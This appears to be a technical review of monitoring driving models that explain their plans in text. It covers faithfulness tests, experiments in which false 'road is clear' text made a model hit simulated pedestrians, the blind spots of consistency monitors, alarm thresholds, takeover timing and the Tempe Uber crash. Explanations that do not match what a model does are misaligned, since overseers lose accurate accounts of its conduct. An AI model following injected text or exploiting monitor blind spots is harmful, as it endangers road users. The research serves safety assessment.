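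Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the same street, a text about stopping for a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel in the first two seconds by 0.35 metres, one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and one about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The braking effects added up as the car drove. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a stationary car, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal. The acceleration text had no clear effect over the same drive, but it did on a suburban road. There, the unmodified model got stuck in all four attempts, and its explanations mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. With the acceleration text, it finished the route every time.

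Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road and kept telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. With its own text, the model always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four out of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the model stopped every time despite the false text. The researchers conclude that text can override what the cameras show when an obstacle is inconspicuous, but not when it dominates the view.

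These effects may be larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real camera images, and CARLA's computer graphics differ from that training data. If the models get less information from these graphics, they may rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured sizes as upper limits, but expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads. ORION was trained on CARLA images, so this caveat does not apply to its results.

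### Edited text and real camera images

Manalu and colleagues repeated the test with real recordings, including 349 driving events in the format that the Alpamayo models normally use. They edited each explanation in several ways and measured how far the path moved. Since any change of wording can shift a path a little, they also paraphrased each explanation without changing its meaning and subtracted that effect:

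Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

where d is the average distance between the new path and the path the model plans with its own text. The table gives Δ in metres for each edit. The last row gives the effect of blanking the cameras, for scale. The ORION results come from a different set of recordings.

| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
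| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Rewrite the decision to a different one | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Negate the decision | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning, while Alpamayo 1.5 did the opposite. The two teams' results for ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 therefore agree, even though one team used simulated images and the other used real ones.

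Manalu and colleagues describe the link between text and path as weak because even the strongest edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, since it leaves the planner without images. The same edit moved the end of the path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. These figures measure how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the text called for. The signed distances in *VLADriveBench* are better evidence of direction.

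Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's explanation moved the path no further than paraphrasing it did, but contradicting the explanation moved the path a lot. The model can apparently plan from the images alone and still follow an explanation that conflicts with them. A large response to a false explanation therefore does not show that the model needs its explanation in ordinary driving.

Training probably matters too. The public version of Alpamayo-R1, which did not receive the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 did, responded less to the text in both studies. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with strengthening the response to the text, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and was trained on more data. Similar training may not have this effect in other models. When Karnik and colleagues edited the reasoning of a robot-arm model trained in a similar way, its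 movements did not change in the intended direction.

One result conflicts with the others. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 explanations that called for incompatible manoeuvres in a single scene. Its path stayed the same, even when they masked various inputs. One scene cannot outweigh the hundreds in which an effect was found, but an average effect may be absent in a particular situation. An assessor who sees no effect also has to confirm that the new text reached the planner.

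Manalu and colleagues also digitally removed the object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, together with its shadow and reflections. They then had the models explain the edited scenes. None of the new explanations described the removed object as still present, so the text reflected the change in the scene. The path did not always change with the text. In one example, the stated manoeuvre changed from nudging right to nudging left, while Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed almost the same. This is the opposite of a silent failure, and a monitor that compares text and path could detect it. The researchers inspected every case but do not report how often this happened.

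In their most striking result, when Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described a move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what guessing would achieve. This figure is hard to interpret because the test used the end of the path and ignored the shape of the road. At 10 metres per second, a plan covers 64 metres, and even a gentle bend with a radius of a kilometre shifts its end sideways by about 2 metres, enough to hide a one-metre nudge around a parked car. The trash-bin example from Yu and colleagues would fail this test for the same reason.

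Mayumu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-R1 carried out every nudge it stated. Using recordings from the same collection, Manalu and colleagues found that the model's path ended on the stated side in 59 of 121 scenes. The same model can therefore look perfect or no better than chance, depending on which of two simple rules is used to check it.

### What agreement shows

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes useful reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be useful without being faithful. For example, learning to write explanations might help a model detect cyclists, even if it never uses the finished text to choose its action.

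Researchers compared versions of an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples to see whether better driving comes with better reasoning. The model's path often moved closer to the human driver's even when its explanation stayed the same or got worse. Better driving is therefore not evidence that the explanation has become more trustworthy.

They also set out what agreement can prove. In their strictest definition, a faithful model works as a chain: the scene leads to a description, the description to a justification, the justification to a manoeuvre and the manoeuvre to a path. Five comparisons test the chain:

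F = R(scene, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, manoeuvre) × R(manoeuvre, path) × R(justification, path)

Each R is 1 if the two items are consistent and 0 if not, so a single mismatch makes F zero. If every link works as it should and the judge makes no mistakes, a faithful model always scores 1. But a score of 1 does not prove this kind of faithfulness, because a model can also get it by choosing its path directly from the images and producing a matching explanation alongside it.

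The argument depends on a strict definition, under which information about the scene can affect the planned path only through the text. Alpamayo 1.5 does not meet this definition because its planner also receives the image features directly, so its text can strongly influence the path and still not match it. Meeting the definition is also not clearly a good design goal. In the test with the stopped car, the planner's direct access to the image features presumably prevented a crash that the false text would have caused.

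Foutter and colleagues trained a model to pass more of the five comparisons. On German recordings, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to match human paths. The average distance from the human path grew slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. They then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their model both recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of these images, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about two images, which is too small to establish that consistency training makes a car safer in emergencies.

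Mismatches can serve as a warning even if the explanation is not faithful. Yu and colleagues do not assume that the text causes the path, and an alarm can rely on the statistical link they found between mismatches and unsafe plans. Some independence between text and path even helps, as it does when comparing two separate driving systems.

The opposing argument is that the absence of a warning is reassuring only if the text influences the path. Suppose a car slows at every crossing in a test and its text gives a pedestrian as the reason each time, but the car is copying the one ahead. Text and path agree throughout, so the check raises no warning, yet this gives no reason to expect the car to brake for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead. If the text's mention of a pedestrian had caused the braking, the test results would be a better guide to new situations.

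That conclusion is slightly too strong. In the sample from Yu and colleagues, matched plans were unsafe less often than plans overall, so agreement was some evidence of safety, whether or not the text influenced the path. But this finding applies only to driving similar to the sample. Extending it to new roads or rare hazards requires knowing why the two outputs agreed.

It is not enough for the explanation to influence the driving either, because an error in the explanation can then carry over into the driving, the same risk of common-cause failure as in Commit2Drive's design. When Alpamayo 1.5 followed the false text and drove into the pedestrian, its driving matched the text, so a consistency monitor would not have raised a warning.

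Some designers try to make explanations faithful through the training examples. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses a rule-based planner to produce the example paths and converts the planner's record of its rules and safety checks into the example explanations, so each explanation reflects how the planner chose that path. But the network trained on these examples can still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so it needs the same tests as any other model.

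### A test procedure for an assessor

An assessor, such as a regulator or safety engineer, could combine these experiments. Text replacement requires access to the inside of the model, so the developer has to provide that access.

1. **Measure the effect of chance.** Run each scene several times with different random seeds and record how often the text and the path change. Later tests have to exceed these rates.
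2. **Check the text against the scene.** Ask people to judge the explanation without seeing the path. They should check the facts that support the decision and note any hazard it leaves out, but not expect a list of every object.
3. **Check the text against the path.** Use lane positions and the distances to other vehicles, and allow for stops beyond the end of the plan. Have at least two people label every case independently.
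4. **Replace the text.** Reinsert the model's own text first, which should change nothing. Then try a paraphrase, shuffled words, no text and the opposite decision. Only a change of meaning should have a large effect, and the path should move in the direction the new text calls for.
5. **Change the scene.** Remove the object that the model gives as its reason, and in a separate run remove one that should not matter. The text and path should respond to the first change but not the second.
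6. **Insert false reassurance.** In a simulator, place hazards on the road and give the model text about a clear road. Vary how visible the hazards are and count the collisions. Use images as close as possible to those the model was trained on.
7. **Count the unsafe plans that raise no alarm.** Include silent failures and false explanations that match the path. To be reasonably confident that a monitor misses fewer than 10% of unsafe plans, the assessor needs about 30 of them without a single miss. The main sample from Yu and colleagues contained nine.

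If mismatches predict unsafe plans but the meaning of the text has no effect, as with ORION, the comparison may still be useful as an alarm, but the developer should not treat the explanation as an account of why the car acted. If the meaning does affect the path, as with Alpamayo 1.5, the developer also needs a safeguard against false text. The assessor should repeat the tests after every retraining and on the smaller model that will run in the car, since even two closely related Alpamayo models gave different results.

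## Setting the alarm threshold

Once a comparison is known to signal problems, the designer has to decide how large a mismatch must be before the car reacts. Reacting to smaller mismatches catches more real problems but raises more false alarms. Yu and colleagues tested this trade-off by varying which of the judge's scores raise an alarm in their lane-aware monitor. The scores run from 1 for a clear mismatch to 5 for clear agreement.

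The counts below follow from the published rates for Opus 5.5, and the ranges cover all four judges.

| Scores that raise an alarm | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Precision, all judges | Recall, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 77–88% | 27–42% |
| 1 or 2 | 21 | 4 | 51–84% | 81–88% |
| 1 to 3 | 25 | 17 | 47–68% | 88–96% |
| 1 to 4 | 26 | 51 | 30–45% | 92–100% |

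Raising an alarm on scores of 1 or 2 gives the best F1 score for every judge, but F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. Yu and colleagues suggest the strictest setting for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the most lenient for a minor one, such as logging the plan for review. They compared the settings on plans they had already labelled, so the table shows how much the monitor's results depend on the threshold, but not which setting would work best on new plans.

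### Precision on ordinary roads

These precision figures come from a sample in which 26% of the plans were mismatches. To estimate precision elsewhere, let b be the share of moments with real trouble, r the recall, and f the false alarm rate, which is the share of trouble-free moments that raise an alarm. Out of N moments, bN contain trouble, and rbN of those raise a correct alarm. The other (1 − b)N moments produce f(1 − b)N false alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

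precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

It is often easier to work with the ratio of correct to false alarms:

correct ÷ false = (r ÷ f) × (b ÷ (1 − b))

The first factor depends on the monitor and its threshold, and the second on how common trouble is. If only 1% of plans were mismatches, the precision of the strictest setting with Opus 5.5 would fall from 88% to about 17%. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on a false alarm rate measured from a single false alarm.

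This problem is much older than VLA models. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that most of a collision-warning system's alarms can be false, even if the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate, because collisions are so rare.

### False alarms per hour in the Tesla study

For the Tesla disagreement function that Fridman and colleagues tested, the formula gives the same precision of about 20% as the earlier estimate. With the 6,500 disengagement periods filling 2.6% of the 420 hours and both error rates at 9.6%,

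precision = (0.904 × 0.0258) ÷ (0.904 × 0.0258 + 0.096 × 0.9742) ≈ 0.20

An hour contains 3,600 one-second windows. About 93 fall in disengagement periods, and 84 of those raise an alarm. The other 3,507 windows produce about 337 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that all 6,500 disengagements fall within the 420 hours, that their periods do not overlap, and that the ordinary windows in the test are typical of ordinary driving. It also treats the two error rates as equal because Fridman and colleagues give only their mean, but the rates may differ. If the function missed 14.2% of disengagement windows and gave false alarms in 5% of ordinary ones, the mean would be the same but precision would be about 31%.

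The calculation treats alarms in consecutive one-second windows as separate, but a driver would hear them as one warning. If false alarms came in runs of five seconds, the driver would still hear about 67 false warnings an hour, more than one a minute. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 9.6% to about 2.4%.

### When unsafe plans are rare

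Precision falls much further when the aim is to find unsafe plans. The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 had a recall of 78% and a false alarm rate of 20% for these plans. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe on the road, the monitor would raise an average of 0.78 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones per 10,000 plans, so only about one alarm in 2,500 would be correct. This hypothetical rate is high, because at ten plans a second it would produce an unsafe plan about every 17 minutes.

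Higher recall would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the monitor caught every unsafe plan, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct. At the original recall, half of the alarms would be correct only if the monitor flagged no more than about one safe plan in 13,000.

The calculation assumes that the rates from the 100 test plans hold on the road. Routine driving might produce fewer false alarms than that deliberately varied sample, but the false alarm rate would have to be several thousand times lower for most alarms to be correct.

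### Waiting for a second flag

The designer can also make the car respond only if a mismatch persists, since the next plan may correct a bad one. Yu and colleagues tested this using Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, on 92 plans for which they also had the four preceding plans. The counts are again calculated from the published rates.

| Alarm rule | Mismatches found (of 25) | False alarms (of 67) | Precision | Recall |
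|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan flagged | 22 | 16 | 58% | 88% |
| Two flags in a row | 15 | 2 | 88% | 60% |
| Three flags in a row | 11 | 2 | 85% | 44% |
| Two of the last three | 19 | 16 | 54% | 76% |
| Three of the last five | 17 | 19 | 47% | 68% |
| Recent flags weighted more | 19 | 15 | 56% | 76% |

Requiring two flags in a row removed 14 of the 16 false alarms but lost seven correct ones. Requiring a third flag lost four more correct alarms without removing another false one. The voting rules did worse than the single flag on both precision and recall. One likely reason is that they can raise an alarm because of earlier plans even when the current plan is fine.

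Most false flags in this test disappeared by themselves. A persistence rule would not help with a monitor that consistently misreads a scene, because the monitor would keep flagging it.

### What the wait costs in metres

A car travelling at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 3 metres while waiting a tenth of a second for the next plan, and 6 metres in total while waiting for a third. It covers 20 metres in the two-thirds of a second that the Tesla function takes to react to a steady gap of 5 degrees.

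Braking a few metres later can turn a safe stop into a collision. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop from about 108 km/h. If it starts braking 3 metres too late to stop before an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h, and if it starts 20 metres too late, at about 64 km/h.

The judge's processing time adds to this. The car would travel 915 metres while Qwen3.5-4B produced a typical verdict, and about 112 metres with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A single copy of DeepSeek could check only about one plan in 38. Two DeepSeek verdicts in a row would take 7.5 seconds, which is longer than a plan covers, so a persistence rule is practical only with a much faster judge.

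*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of alarm in 2,000 scenarios in which six other vehicles crossed the path of a simulated model car. One alarm measured how hard the car's controller was working to avoid obstacles, and the other consisted of 15 checks on distance and closing speed. The researchers had set each threshold on separate scenarios to catch as many collisions as possible while raising false alarms in at most 10% of harmless cases.

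In 309 scenarios, the car crashed even though braking after the start could have prevented it. Chahine and colleagues counted a warning as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking would work. Together, the two kinds of alarm gave timely warning of 231 of these collisions. There was also an alarm in each of the other 78, but it typically came 0.05 seconds after that last moment. Waiting for one more plan, as in the two-flag rule, would take twice as long. The figure of 231 may overstate how well the alarms work, because the researchers did not check how many false alarms the two kinds raised together.

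### A budget for human driving

In an early study, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) set the threshold by how much of the driving a human would do. They trained one network to drive from camera video and a second to predict when the first would fail. They split about 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland into thirds, one for training each network and one for testing. They counted it as a failure when the first network's steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a set limit at some point in the next two seconds.

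The researchers then ranked the test scenes by predicted risk and handed the riskiest ones to the human. They compared this with handing over control at regular intervals for the same share of the time. The table shows the estimated share of failures each method avoided.

| Human driving | Regular intervals | Limit 5° or 2 km/h | Limit 7° or 3 km/h | Limit 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 27% | 41% |
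| 20% | 20% | 30% | 47% | 63% |
| 40% | 40% | 56% | 72% | 87% |

These are estimates because Hecker and colleagues report only a "safety gain" over handovers at regular intervals, which reaches 349.9%, and do not define it. The table is based on the assumption that the gain compares the numbers of failures that remain. It cannot be the increase in failures avoided, because regular handovers for 40% of the time already avoid 40% of failures, and avoiding all of them would be an increase of only 150%.

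Prediction helped least under the tightest limit. Hecker and colleagues suggest that noise in the recorded driving matters more at that limit. Under a tight limit, more scenes also count as failures, so the same amount of human driving covers a smaller share of those failures.

The results treat the human as a perfect driver, because failure is defined as departing from what the human did. The calculation also assumes that the human takes over instantly and drives as well as someone who had been driving all along. It limits the time the human spends driving but not the number of handovers, so ten per cent of an hour could be one six-minute stretch or 180 takeovers of two seconds each.

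Some failures were not dangerous. The driving network did not know the route, so it often failed at junctions by not guessing which way the driver would turn. Ranking all the test scenes also requires knowing every score, but a car on the road has to decide before seeing the rest of the drive.

A more recent result suggests that ranking plans by risk still works when the planner receives a route command. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* found that setting aside the riskiest 20% of VAD's plans cut the failure rate among the rest from 31.4% to 17.1%. A perfect human taking over in those cases would have avoided about 57% of the failures. Here too, failure mostly meant being far from a human driver's path.

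### Pricing the responses

To choose a threshold, the designer first has to put a price on each response. Let B be the harm that a correct alarm prevents on average, and C the cost of a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile when precision × B exceeds (1 − precision) × C, which means that

precision > C ÷ (B + C)

The invented prices below show how different the requirements can be.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Saving from a correct alarm (B) | Lowest worthwhile precision |
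|---|---|---|---|
| Log the plan | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Alert the driver | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Stop the car | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% |

Given these trade-offs, an alarm with 20% precision would justify an alert but not a stop, and one that is correct once in 2,500 times would not even justify logging.

The designer has to count the danger to others as part of the harm from a false stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* notes that braking hard for no reason can be dangerous at high speed with a car behind. The harm from a false alert includes its effect on how drivers react to later alerts. A correct alarm is less useful the later it comes, so the designer has to estimate its benefit at the moment when the car would respond.

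The balance between false alarms and missed dangers can be very different in other machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with an aircraft system that automatically avoids hitting the ground. The aircraft system must produce very few false alarms because interrupting a mission has serious consequences. Lift doors must almost never fail to detect a person in the way, but reopening unnecessarily does little harm.

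*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of reasoning to simulated robot arms. When an alarm made the arm stop and start again, even a detector that caught every failure could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the wasted restarts outweighed its benefit. For one real monitor, the limit was 1.0%, but it raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful runs. Having the arm back off and carry on instead cut the loss by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not clearly make any monitor worthwhile in the main tests.

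The researchers also tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost directly. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on new runs. A monitor may therefore be accurate but not worth acting on. These limits do not apply to cars, because every failure in the experiment was a robot running out of time. A crash is far worse than a timeout, so more false alarms could be acceptable in a car.

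### Choosing a threshold for each response

The designer can then set a separate threshold for each response. With the 1-to-5 score, for example, the car might log plans that score 4 or less, alert the driver at 2 or less, and stop only at 1. The minimum precision should apply to the alarms added by each looser threshold, not just to all alarms combined. For Opus 5.5, alarms at scores of 4 or less have an overall precision of 34%, but only one of the 35 alarms added by including scores of 4 is correct.

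Another approach starts with an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5% of drives. The designer runs the monitor on many trouble-free drives, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that only 5% of those scores exceed it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a more elaborate version for robots, with a threshold that changes during each run. This approach, called conformal prediction, can guarantee a limit on false alarms but not on misses, and the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

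The limit also applies to whole runs, so it is much stricter than the same percentage limit applied to one-second windows. If each run is an hour-long drive, a 5% limit allows false alarms in one drive in 20. In the Tesla calculation, a 5% rate per window would mean about 175 false alarms every hour.

Alarm thresholds need testing on new data. In *RESCUE*, thresholds chosen to give a 5% false alarm rate produced rates of about 7% with one monitor and 26.5% with another.

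Ordinary driving is the right place to measure false alarms, but it contains too few dangerous moments to measure recall. A developer can measure recall in simulated hazards, then use the precision formula to combine the two rates with an estimate of how often the hazards occur on the road. To be 95% confident that false stops occur less than once in 10,000 hours, the developer needs about 30,000 hours of ordinary driving without one.

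Results should also be evaluated separately for each type of road. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, the best monitor for large sideways errors had an AUROC of 90.9% overall but only about 70% on sharp curves. For heading errors, the best monitor reached 92.5% overall, but all the monitors were close to chance on sharp curves. The monitors were mostly distinguishing turns, which produce more errors, from straight roads. A single threshold might therefore flag turns in general without picking out the ones with large errors.

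### Rechecking after an update

A software update can change how often an alarm sounds even if the threshold stays the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes an update, released by Tesla late on 23 October 2021, that caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. These happened because a communication fault between two chips when the car woke from a low-power mode could make the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Customers began reporting false alarms the next morning. Tesla turned off the warnings and automatic braking on affected cars and released a fix on 25 October. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

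Replacing the driving model can also stop the monitor from giving bad plans higher scores than good ones. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with recordings of real robot arms. When the task or the version of the robot's model changed, the AUROC of an unchanged monitor fell from 62% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, because it does not change the order of the scores. Retraining the last layer of the monitor after each run, using only whether the run succeeded, raised the AUROC to 66%. A car has fewer failures to learn from, and a drive that ends without a crash may still have included unsafe plans. So after each update, a developer needs to run the monitor on a fixed set of plans labelled good or bad, and retrain it if the scores no longer separate them.

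## Responding to an alarm by alerting the driver, handing over control or stopping the car

The car's response to an alarm can range from saving a record to stopping in the road. The best response depends on who is responsible for the driving and how soon the car would reach the danger. The table lists the options roughly in order of how much trouble a false alarm would cause. The times for slowing and stopping assume a speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared.

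| Response | Where it fits | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the two predictions | All levels | None |
| Inform the driver with a quiet message | Levels 2 and 3 | Many seconds, because the driver may not look at once |
| Alert the driver with a sound or vibration | Level 2 | The driver's reaction plus the manoeuvre |
| Request a takeover | Level 3 | About 10 seconds |
| Replan | All levels | A fraction of a second, if a safe alternative is ready |
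| Slow down | All levels | 2.5 seconds to halve the speed |
| Stop | Levels 3 and 4, or Level 2 if the driver does not respond | 5 seconds |
| Ask a remote operator | Level 4 | Too long for an immediate hazard |

The order is not strict. Replanning barely affects the passengers if the new plan is as good as the old one, while a needless takeover request interrupts whatever they were doing. A car can also combine responses, for example by slowing down while it waits for the driver to take over.

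A remote operator cannot deal with a hazard two seconds ahead, because receiving the video and understanding the scene takes too long. The car must first make itself safe, and the operator can then help it move off again. This help depends on a data connection, which may be missing where the car has stopped.

### Adding up the seconds

A response works only if the car completes it before reaching the hazard. For a stop, the condition is

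T ≥ t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + v ÷ (2a)

T is the time the car would take to reach the hazard at its current speed, v. The car needs t₁ to detect the mismatch and t₂ to confirm it, for instance by waiting for a second flag. The driver takes t₃ to react, which is zero if the car brakes by itself. The last term converts the braking distance, v² ÷ (2a), into seconds of driving at the current speed, where a is the deceleration.

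Suppose two plans conflict because of an obstacle 120 metres ahead. Detection and confirmation take 0.1 seconds each, the driver takes 3 seconds to respond, and the car then brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared. The table shows the distance the car covers in each step.

| Step | At 20 m/s (72 km/h) | At 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and confirming | 4 m | 6 m |
| Driver's reaction | 60 m | 90 m |
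| Braking | 29 m | 64 m |
| Total with a driver | 93 m | 160 m |
| Total with automatic braking | 33 m | 70 m |

The slower car stops 27 metres short of the obstacle. The faster car is 24 metres from the obstacle when the driver brakes, and hits it at about 85 km/h. Automatic braking would stop either car in time.

The 3-second figure comes from an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which found that a trained test operator once took control 3 seconds after an alert that the automation was switching off. This is a single measurement of someone paid to watch the road, so other drivers could easily take longer.

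The spread of takeover times matters as much as the average. The slower car in the example can stop in time if the driver reacts within 4.4 seconds. Suppose five drivers take 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 9 seconds. Their average of 4 seconds is within this limit, but the fifth driver still crashes. A designer should allow enough time for a slow driver and decide what the car will do if even that time runs out.

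An alarm that compares planned trajectories cannot detect a conflict beyond the end of the plans. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins its fallback. Alpamayo's plans cover only 6.4 seconds, so comparing them cannot give that much notice of a particular obstacle. The comparison could still support a takeover request when the problem lasts, as when fog makes two systems disagree repeatedly.

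### The first seconds after a handover

Atakishiyev and colleagues divide a takeover into two steps. The driver first takes the controls, then has to carry out the right manoeuvre. A time budget that ends when the driver touches the wheel leaves out the second step.

In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well people steer and use the pedals early in a takeover. They note that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. They also describe an earlier attempt to tell good control from bad in the first three seconds, which used several physiological measurements and information about the situation but reached an F1 score of only 64%.

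Their own model represents three human limits: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting. It updates its estimate of each limit as the driver steers, brakes or accelerates. In tests with 41 people, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that did not adapt. After the driver has formally taken over, a car could use such a prediction to keep its emergency braking ready or to correct a dangerous input.

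Asking drivers whether they are ready is also an unreliable test. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have looked up only because the car asked, and may have answered out of confidence in the car rather than because they understood which lane was open. A follow-up question could reveal this, but it would take time and attention that the driver needs for the manoeuvre. Feng therefore argues that the car's safety limits must hold throughout the exchange, including before the driver answers.

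### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with one operator on board. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in its report HAR-19/03.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
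| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
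| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back emergency braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object with no past movement and predicted she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough, it predicted she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

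The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began a one-second pause, which Uber called action suppression, to check the hazard or wait for the operator to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber had added the pause because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Designers face the same trade-off when choosing a threshold.

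After the pause, the software still did not brake hard. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. If the software could not avoid a crash within those limits, it only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when it detected the emergency. Braking from that moment under Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 30 to 35 mph. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared), which would stop it in about 21 metres. With immediate full braking, it would have stopped just in time or hit her at a much lower speed.

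The operator was the main safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. In the preceding three minutes, she had looked down 23 times. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber's practices also contributed. The company had cameras that could show inattention but rarely checked the recordings, and Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

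About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had responded to an alert within 3 seconds. This time the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to respond as she had before.

### What an earlier alarm could have done

The changing classifications were a disagreement signal, because successive predictions about the same object did not match. Suppose a monitor had raised an alarm at the third change, about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 72 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in 50 metres, leaving about a second to confirm the alarm before braking.

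Handing control to a driver at the same moment might have failed. A driver who took 3 seconds to respond would have had about 12 metres left, and hard braking over that distance would have slowed the car only to about 34 mph. The alarm could therefore have prevented the crash if it had triggered automatic braking, but not if a driver had needed 3 seconds to take over. An attentive operator might have acted sooner or steered around her.

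This calculation relies on hindsight. Classifications may also change repeatedly for harmless objects such as bushes and signs, and braking for each one would create new dangers. A more practical rule might slow the car only for objects moving towards its lane. But that rule would also need the tracking history that Uber's software discarded.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could also have helped, but Uber's design switched them off whenever its automation was driving. Volvo simulated how they would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result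 might have been worse.

Volvo and Uber had considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. A designer who adds a second system has to resolve such conflicts before that system can help.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when that cannot prevent a crash. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, though this was the company's own estimate for a crash it already knew about.

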